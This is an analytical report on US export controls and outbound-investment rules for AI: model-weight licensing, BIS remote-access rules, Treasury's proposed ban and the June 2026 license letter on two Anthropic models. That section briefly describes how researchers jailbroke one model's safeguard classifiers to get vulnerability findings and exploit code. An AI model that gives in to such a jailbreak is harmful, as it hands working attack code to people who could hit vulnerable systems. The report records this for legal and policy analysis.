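If an agency stops enforcing a license requirement without repealing it, exporting without a license still violates the regulations, and the agency or a later administration can decide to enforce the requirement.

Suppose an American laboratory wanted to send the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to an Indian company. No published model was as capable, and the laboratory knew of no military use. Its position depended on the date:

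| Date of export | License required under ECCN 4E091? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | No, because compliance was not yet due | None |
| May 15, 2025, to November 18, 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | BIS had ordered its officials not to enforce the requirement |
| From November 19, 2026 | No, because the entry no longer exists | None under this entry |

If the laboratory sent the weights in July 2025 without a license, it relied on a promise from BIS. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so the risk would last until July 2030, into the next presidential term. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. A data-center operator that stored the weights for the Indian company, knowing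 they had been exported without a license, might itself have violated this prohibition.

A prosecution would be hard to justify, since the laboratory could argue that it had relied on a public statement by the agency in charge. Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule. The November 2026 repeal removed the requirement for later exports. A repeal does not ordinarily make an earlier violation lawful, but it makes a case over that violation even less likely.

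### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei models. The other two were about American chips and the training of AI models.

BIS's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) explains when existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence may require a license. It covers three kinds of activity:

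1. Sending advanced chips to anyone, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them to train AI models for a party headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
2. Changing the use or user of chips that a provider already has, so that they will be used for such training.
3. Support by a "U.S. person" for such training, including work under a contract.

The license requirement may arise if the exporter, provider or US person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing only that the customer is Chinese is not enough. Companies may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out how the model will be used.

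BIS's policy statement defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. This definition comes almost word for word from the preamble to the diffusion rule, but BIS dropped the compute threshold that had limited it and did not say how much data counts as "large quantities". The press release described the guidance as covering both training and inference (running a finished model), but the policy statement mentions only training.

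ECCN 4E091 used a training-compute threshold, whereas the policy statement depends on what the exporter knows about the model's use. In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider in Malaysia wants American chips to train a model for a Chinese missile designer. The statement can apply if the exporter knows about the missile work, even though training takes only 10^21 operations, far below the old threshold. If the provider instead wants the chips to train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer, the statement does not apply unless the exporter knows of a prohibited use, even though training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the old threshold.

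The policy statement thus resembles Treasury's end-use test more than Commerce's old definition. It suits the goal of stopping weapons programs but does little about a general-purpose model that a military might adopt after training. The wording also leaves a gap for subsidiaries, because it refers to parties "headquartered" in the listed countries and does not mention their parent companies. A Chinese group could have argued that the statement did not cover its subsidiary headquartered in Singapore, though BIS could have replied that the subsidiary was training the model on the group's behalf.

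The statement was guidance, not a new regulation, and BIS wrote that the activities "may" trigger a license requirement. BIS could still penalize exporters under the existing regulations. It also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for such training even if they had not violated the EAR.

BIS's guidance on preventing chip diversion includes a numerical threshold, measured in electrical power. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, exporters should look more closely at data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because such sites may have enough chips to train models for countries of concern. Reaching 10 megawatts is a warning sign and does not by itself create a license requirement.

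### The drafts and the rule of November 2026

Commerce took a year and a half to issue the regulation it had promised. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it in mid-March without announcing an alternative. Tech Jacks Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, relaying a Reuters report, described the draft as covering global chip exports. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported plans for what it called a cut-down diffusion rule.

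BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published and effective on November 19, 2026. BIS wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the interim final rule's Federal Register citation.

The repeal removes most of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept one license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. It did not replace the entry for weights, so the special rule for weights trained abroad on American chips no longer covers anything. The new controls apply to chips and related items.

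BIS still refers to the danger of "advanced SI models". "SI" is only the administration's name for AI, which BIS uses under an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new license requirement does not depend on how advanced a customer's model is or how many operations its training takes.

The license requirement depends on the chips that the customer can use. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This includes such companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The amount is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

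A chip that can perform 10^15 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. If each sustains 40 percent of its peak speed, together they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The table compares how much training each threshold would allow in 90 days with the same type of chip. The power figure is based on an assumed draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power.

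| Commerce measure | Threshold | Training possible in 90 days at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, January 2025 | 10^26 training operations | Not applicable, because the threshold is a total |
| Policy statement, May 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| Diversion guidance, May 2025 | 10 megawatts | About 2.2 × 10^25 operations |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 TPP | About 2.3 × 10^24 operations |

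A limit on chips is easier for a data center to apply than a limit on training operations, because the operator knows which chips it has assigned to each customer. The chip limit also covers running models, which ECCN 4E091 did not count. Customers cannot avoid it by dividing their work between networked sites, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. But a company just below the threshold can train for as long as it likes, so its total number of operations is not limited.

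BIS excluded one type of AI system from the requirement, "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. A Chinese video app could therefore rent 5,000 of these chips abroad to choose which clips to show its users without triggering the requirement. But if it used them to train a chatbot, and the data center's chip supplier knew about the arrangement, the supplier would need a license. Because the same chips can do both jobs, the supplier has to find out what the customer runs on them as well as how many it uses.

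BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the rule. For now, an American laboratory can send closed weights to most foreign customers without a license, however much compute it used to train the model. It must still comply with the general controls on weapons, military intelligence and listed companies, and with any license requirement that BIS imposes on a particular model by letter.

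## The June 2026 license requirement for two named models

A year after Commerce stopped enforcing its control on model weights, it restricted two AI models by letter. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to release either one to a foreign person. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening. Commerce eased the requirement two weeks later and withdrew it on June 30.

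### The 18 days of the control

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

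Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models", including deemed exports, to any destination or any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

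A foreign person is an individual who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or an organization not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison, a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m., and an error message came at 9:59 (Willison 2026).

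Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to the organizations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved. Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

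### The government's concern and Anthropic's answer

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's first letter noted a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick did not explain what evidence pointed to that risk. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller public account, summarized in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem or take the model down. Semafor reported a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

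Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

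These results are good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave foreign militaries nothing new, but they don't show that the models posed no risk. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have exposed the same abilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

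### How an is-informed letter works

Part 744 of the EAR allows BIS to require a license based on who might use an item and for what, even if the control list does not require one. BIS can impose this requirement on a single exporter by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter binds the company immediately, without a public comment period, and BIS does not publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

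The June 12 letter followed the usual procedure. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's online system, and the requirement would last until BIS replaced it with another letter. Unlike earlier letters, which dealt with specific customers, this one covered every foreign person.

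The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act** authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

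Mayer Brown found some public support for the first ground, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But section 744.22 deals with the intelligence services of particular countries, and Commerce's letter also required a license for a Canadian accountant. For the second ground, section 4817 requires Commerce to go through an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties asked whether Commerce had done so.

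Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that BIS had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. That answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), but it does not settle the representatives' question about how Commerce identifies a technology under section 4817, whatever form the resulting control takes.

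Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said BIS had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a representative asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

### Two names as a definition

Lutnick named two products, whereas ECCN 4E091 had described a class of models and each exporter had to work out whether its own model belonged to it. He gave no compute figure, benchmark score or other criterion, so Anthropic did not have to calculate anything to determine whether its models were covered, and no other developer could tell whether its model might be next.

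Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so their names mainly distinguish two sets of safeguards and two groups of users. Neither safeguards nor users affected how a model was classified under ECCN 4E091. In its June 26 letter, however, Commerce treated the two products differently. The one with fewer safeguards became available again first because Commerce had approved the organizations that would use it.

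Identifying a model by name also leaves the status of later versions unclear. Under ECCN 4E091, a fine-tuned version of a controlled closed model stayed controlled. If Anthropic had fine-tuned Fable 5 and sold it under another name, lawyers could have argued over whether the letter still applied. Commerce dealt with future models by agreement instead. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the June 30 letter cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious activity and to work with the government on releasing "current and future models". Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises.

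The control covered using the models as well as possessing their weights. The main sentence of the June 12 letter does not mention prompts, but Anthropic understood it as an order to suspend "all access" by foreign nationals. Lutnick's second letter supports that reading. He wrote that safeguards were now in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, and he gave them access by removing the license requirement for exports to those partners.

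The June 12 letter required Anthropic to get a license for people such as a French engineer on its permanent staff in San Francisco who works with the weights, an Indian student in Boston who uses Fable 5 for homework, and a hospital technician in Lyon who asks it about a software update. The diffusion rule would have exempted the engineer and placed no new restriction on the other two, because it did not restrict remote use.

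### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When the technician in Lyon sends a prompt, only text comes back. To require a license, Commerce has to identify something controlled that Anthropic sent abroad or released to a foreign person. Lawyers have discussed three possibilities:

| What counts as the export | Who is affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
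| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter named models, not answers |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible and thought it applied most clearly to model weights. A control limited to weights would not have affected customers, but it could have denied access to some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

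The theory about answers relies on the EAR's definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and a user who reads them has clearly received them, but homework help does not qualify. As Rozenshtein pointed out, Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

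Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this as an explanation of the letter, which did not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone make. The essay also doubts that using a model counts as a "release" of its technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not enough and that a release must reveal the technology, but Fable users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

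BIS's advisory opinions also support this view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown noted that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The opinions are better evidence than the bill, since Congress sometimes writes bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

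Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for the student in Boston but less well for users abroad, because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States. The comparison also does not remove the worry about a laboratory that collects millions of answers.

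The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published technology and software. That argument seems weak because Anthropic had given the public access to a service but had not published the weights. It could also hardly claim both that users never receive the model and that the public already has it.

Other laws would not clearly have helped the government. Treasury's sanctions on Russia, issued under IEEPA, already cover some cloud services, but IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

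Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Commerce withdrew the control a week later, which removed the restriction Legion was challenging and much of the court's reason to rule on that argument. When BIS regulated remote access to computing power in November 2026, it attached the license requirement to exports of chips and did not rely on the theory that use is an export.

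### Naming compared with a threshold

A license requirement for named models can take effect much faster than a threshold. Lutnick's letter took effect the day he sent it, while exporters had four months to prepare for the diffusion rule's threshold. But once a threshold is in force, a developer needs a license before it first exports a covered model. Commerce named Fable 5 three days after launch, when Anthropic had already deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, and the shutdown disrupted customers.

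Naming a model is more precise than setting a compute threshold. It lets regulators control a model for a dangerous ability that has little to do with its size, without restricting harmless models that took as many operations to train. But it can also miss close substitutes. Anthropic's tests suggest that a foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7. In 2025, BIS declined to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, partly because foreign developers offered equivalents. Commerce could have answered that objection in the June letter with evidence that Mythos 5 had abilities no foreign model matched, but it published no such evidence.

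Developers get far less notice from a named control than from a compute threshold, which they can check before training starts. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. Several of the twelve questions from Liccardo and his colleagues were about this problem. They asked:

- when the government first raised its concern, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem
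- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard
- what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the requirement or grant a license, and who would decide
- whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know what to look for.

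The most serious objection to naming specific models is the discretion it gives the government. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security wrote that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. A published threshold would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", which gave him power over customers as well as the developer.

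The same discretion made the control easy to end. Anthropic could improve a classifier in two weeks, but under a training-compute threshold the improved model would still have needed a license, because no developer can reduce the compute it has already used for training.

### The testing framework's "covered frontier models"

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order that called for a general definition. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use that process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it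 to other trusted partners.

The order uses a capability test rather than a compute threshold, but it contains no figure or list of benchmarks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) noted in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. A developer that wants to know whether its model qualifies is supposed to ask the government.

The White House presented the voluntary framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models.

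Like ECCN 4E091, the reported definition leaves out open weights. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pointed out that this exempts the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies would have had little reason to volunteer for an American review anyway. The vagueness of "state-of-the-art" matters more for American developers, who have to guess whether the term covers, for example, a model that is second-best at coding.

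The definition was no clearer by September. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that in mid-October the framework was still unpublished and the models it covered were unknown.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies cannot safely ignore the framework. If so, its vague definition could do real harm. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for approval in July before launching the model broadly. The think tank sees the Anthropic letter as an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignore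 the order's process, and that the companies now know this.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. Commerce was still able to impose a license requirement because Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact. A developer can therefore decline a voluntary review and still receive an is-informed letter. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led framework, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

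## The COINS Act and Treasury's definition

The Biden administration wrote both January 2025 rules, the diffusion rule and the outbound rule, and the Trump administration kept only the outbound rule. Commerce never enforced the diffusion rule and repealed it in November 2026. Treasury has applied the outbound rule since January 2, 2025, and Congress gave Treasury's program its own statute, the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

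### Why the outbound rule survived

Commerce complained that the diffusion rule burdened American companies and treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The outbound rule burdens investors too, but it restricts only investment in Chinese companies. It gave allies little reason to object and did not stop American chipmakers or AI laboratories from selling abroad.

The new administration also wanted more investment restrictions. In February 2025, Trump issued a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the memorandum directed Treasury to consider extending the existing restrictions to biotechnology.

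Congress also supported the program. *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, describes a broad bipartisan consensus behind the COINS Act. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, credits a House committee on China with prompting the act and calls it a "forcing function" that made the administration revisit a Biden-era measure.

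The COINS Act orders Treasury to require notifications by a deadline but only permits it to ban investments, so Treasury could have met the deadline with notification rules alone. In October 2026, it instead proposed a ban on investment in every Chinese developer of AI. Pressure from Congress does not explain the ban, which the administration evidently wanted for its own reasons.

### What the act provides on AI

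The COINS Act's technology provisions are in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the part of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act that added a new title to the Defense Production Act. The section lists "Artificial intelligence systems" under both "prohibited technology" and "notifiable technology". Congress did not define the phrase, tie it to any end use or set a compute threshold. Steptoe observed that Congress left those details to Treasury.

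Congress was slightly more specific about chips than about AI. The prohibited list covers "advanced" semiconductor technology, while the notifiable list omits that word, which implies that investments in ordinary chip technology only need to be reported. The AI entries contain no similar wording to guide Treasury.

The COINS Act lets Treasury define the "technical parameters" of each listed technology "as reasonably needed for national security purposes". Treasury may also add categories that "enable the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a country of concern. This requirement is the closest the act comes to an end-use test, but it applies to new categories. Because Congress had already listed AI, Treasury does not have to show that a particular kind of AI system has a military use.

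The table compares the current regulations, in 31 CFR Part 850, with the act and with Treasury's proposed replacement, Part 851.

| | Part 850, in force | COINS Act | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "AI system", defined in section 850.202 | "Artificial intelligence systems", not defined | "Super intelligence system", defined broadly |
| End uses that lead to a ban | Military, government intelligence, mass surveillance | None listed | No end-use test |
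| End uses that lead to notification | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing, control of robotic systems | None listed | No end-use test |
| Compute thresholds | Notifiable above 10^23 operations; prohibited above 10^25, or above 10^24 for primarily biological data | None | None |
| Investment in an AI developer | Prohibited, notifiable or not covered | Treasury must require notification unless it imposes a ban | Prohibited |
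| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro | The same list, but Venezuela does not currently meet the definition |

### A ban without thresholds

*Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the term "super intelligence" comes from the September 29 executive order that renamed AI, so it does not limit the ban to especially capable systems. According to Rhodium Group, the proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

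Part 850 already defines AI systems almost as broadly, but it excludes most harmless ones with tests based on end use and compute. Without those tests, the main limit on the ban would be that a company has to *develop* a system. A Chinese restaurant chain that only buys a chatbot would fall outside the ban, at least if Treasury keeps its current view that buying a system is not developing it.

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu trains a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens to sort customer complaints for online shops. By the formula 6ND (six times parameters times tokens), training takes 1.2 × 10^18 operations, which one chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second can perform in 50 minutes. That is about 1/83,000 of the current notification threshold, so an American fund can now invest in the start-up without notifying Treasury, which would ban the investment under the proposal.

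The ban would also cover developers whose models now fall in the notifiable range, and a Chinese developer could no longer avoid it by training more efficiently.

Rhodium Group attributes this to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to distinguish advanced models. That is a good reason to distrust a fixed compute threshold, since newer models often match older ones with far less computation. But the difficulty of identifying advanced models does not show that investing in a company that develops a simple one is dangerous. It also does not explain why Treasury would drop the end-use tests, because better training methods do not change whether a system is used for targeting.

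Treasury has other arguments for a flat ban, including that a developer's intent is hard to establish and that American money and contacts help a company build its next model. These arguments are strongest for companies that build general-purpose models and weak for the complaint-sorting start-up.

The ban would also deprive Treasury of the information that its low notification threshold was meant to provide. Under the act, investors do not have to notify Treasury of prohibited transactions, so reports of new AI deals would largely stop.

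Opponents could use the act's wording to challenge a ban on all AI systems. Congress described notifiable technology as technology that the "technical thresholds" in Treasury's prohibitions do not already capture. This suggests that Congress expected two tiers, but a ban on all AI systems has no threshold and leaves the AI entry on the notifiable list empty. Treasury has a fairly strong answer. The act defines prohibited technology as technology in the listed areas "as specified by the regulations", and that phrase does not require Treasury to leave out part of an area.

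Congress also advised Treasury to adopt "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives". Investors could argue that a flat ban is the most burdensome alternative. Treasury could reply that a ban would spare them from counting operations and guessing at a founder's intentions. The provision would be a weak basis for a lawsuit because it uses "should" and applies only "to the extent practicable".

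Rhodium Group suggested watching whether Commerce would take the same approach to export controls on AI. Three weeks later, BIS dropped its compute threshold for models, but its new restrictions on remote access do not cover every Chinese company that develops AI.

### Who counts as a covered foreign person

The act uses the outbound rule's term "covered foreign person" but defines it differently. A foreign person qualifies under any of four tests:

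1. It is incorporated in a country of concern, organized under that country's laws or has its principal place of business there.
2. It is a member of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee or of the political leadership of a country of concern.
3. A country of concern, its government, or a person who meets one of the first two tests directs or controls it.
4. Those same owners together hold 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

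None of the act's tests involves technology, so even a Chinese noodle maker fits its definition of a covered foreign person. Investing in the noodle maker remains legal because the act restricts only transactions in a listed technology. Under Part 850, by contrast, a Chinese company becomes a covered foreign person only when it engages in a listed activity.

The third test matters most for AI companies outside China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 30 percent of an AI developer in Singapore and has a contract that lets it choose the developer's managers. The stake is too small to make the developer Chinese under the ownership test, but the act could still cover the developer because of the contract.

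The act's definition is narrower than the current one in its ownership test, which lists governments, political leaders and companies but not ordinary citizens. It would therefore not cover a California start-up that counts as Chinese under Part 850 only because of its founder's stake. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, it is unclear how the two definitions would fit together.

Treasury has proposed to resolve the conflict in favor of wider coverage, as it can because Congress made the definition subject to regulations. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal covers any entity if a Chinese citizen, permanent resident, company or government body can direct its management, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". A California start-up might then count as Chinese if its founder were a Chinese citizen who owned only 40 percent but could appoint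 its managers.

The act also omits a financial test for companies that hold stakes in Chinese developers. Under Part 850, a Japanese company that gets 51 percent of its net income from such stakes can be a covered foreign person. A comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins shows that the act's 50 percent test is based on ownership. The Japanese company would not meet that test if all its shareholders were Japanese. Treasury could add the financial test by regulation.

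### More countries and technologies

Congress wrote the list of countries into the statute, so a president cannot remove one by changing sanctions policy. This could matter for Russia. Wiseman and Tang noted that Treasury published its proposal days after Trump waived sanctions on Russia following a diesel deal. A president could still have Treasury exempt particular activities in the national interest, but Treasury would have to notify Congress within five business days. Venezuela is on the list only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and Treasury stated in a fact sheet cited by Stan that it does not meet the proposed definition today.

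The act puts high-performance computing and supercomputing in a separate category, while Part 850 covers supercomputers under its semiconductor provisions. The separate category could cover companies that build large computing clusters for AI but don't train models. Rhodium Group reports that the proposal would require notification for high-performance computing interconnects, the links that let many chips work on one task, and would ban investment in certain optical components for AI data centers.

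Treasury has already used its power to add technologies by proposing a biotechnology category. The category would overlap with the AI ban because it covers bioinformatics tools and, according to WilmerHale, the use of biological systems to produce pharmaceutical compounds. An investment in the Chinese company BioMap is now notifiable because BioMap developed the protein model xTrimoPGLM. Under the proposal, the AI ban alone would prohibit the investment, and BioMap's drug research might bring it under the biotechnology ban as well.

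Before adding a category or changing technical parameters, Treasury must consult congressional committees and take public comments. It must also report to Congress at least once a year on which technologies it has identified as possible acute threats and which it has removed from the prohibited list. Part 850 requires Treasury to reassess its compute thresholds only "periodically". The chair and senior minority member of a relevant committee can jointly ask Treasury to assess a particular technology, and Treasury must explain its answer. Congress could use this process to press for a new AI threshold, but Treasury would not have to adopt one.

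### Asking Treasury before a deal

Part 850 has no procedure for asking Treasury whether a planned investment is legal. The act requires Treasury to let investors request "non-binding feedback" on whether a transaction would involve a prohibited technology. Treasury can answer confidentially or publish anonymized guidance, and it can limit frivolous requests.

Under the compute thresholds, a fund interested in DeepSeek could have used this process to ask whether the later stages of V4-Pro's training took the model over the threshold for the ban. Under a flat ban, the fund would have fewer questions to ask, mostly about whether a company develops AI and who controls it. A favorable answer would not protect the fund from a later penalty, though Treasury would find it awkward to penalize an investor who had described the deal accurately and followed its advice.

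Congress also authorized, but did not require, a public database of covered foreign persons, which Treasury had refused to publish in 2024. The database would not be exhaustive, so a company's absence from it would not prove that a deal was allowed. Companies could petition for removal, and the public could submit evidence confidentially.

Treasury has the burden of proof in any case it brings under the act. The proposed ban would lighten that burden for AI deals. Treasury would have to prove only that the investor knew, or had reason to know, that it was dealing with a covered foreign person that developed an AI system. It would no longer have to prove how many operations a model took or what its developer intended.

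### What applies now

Part 850 still governs new investments. Treasury confirmed this in FAQs on December 23, 2025, five days after the act became law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Treasury has until March 13, 2027, 450 days after enactment, to issue new regulations. The act does not end Part 850 if Treasury misses that deadline, and Treasury must give investors a reasonable time to comply with the new rules.

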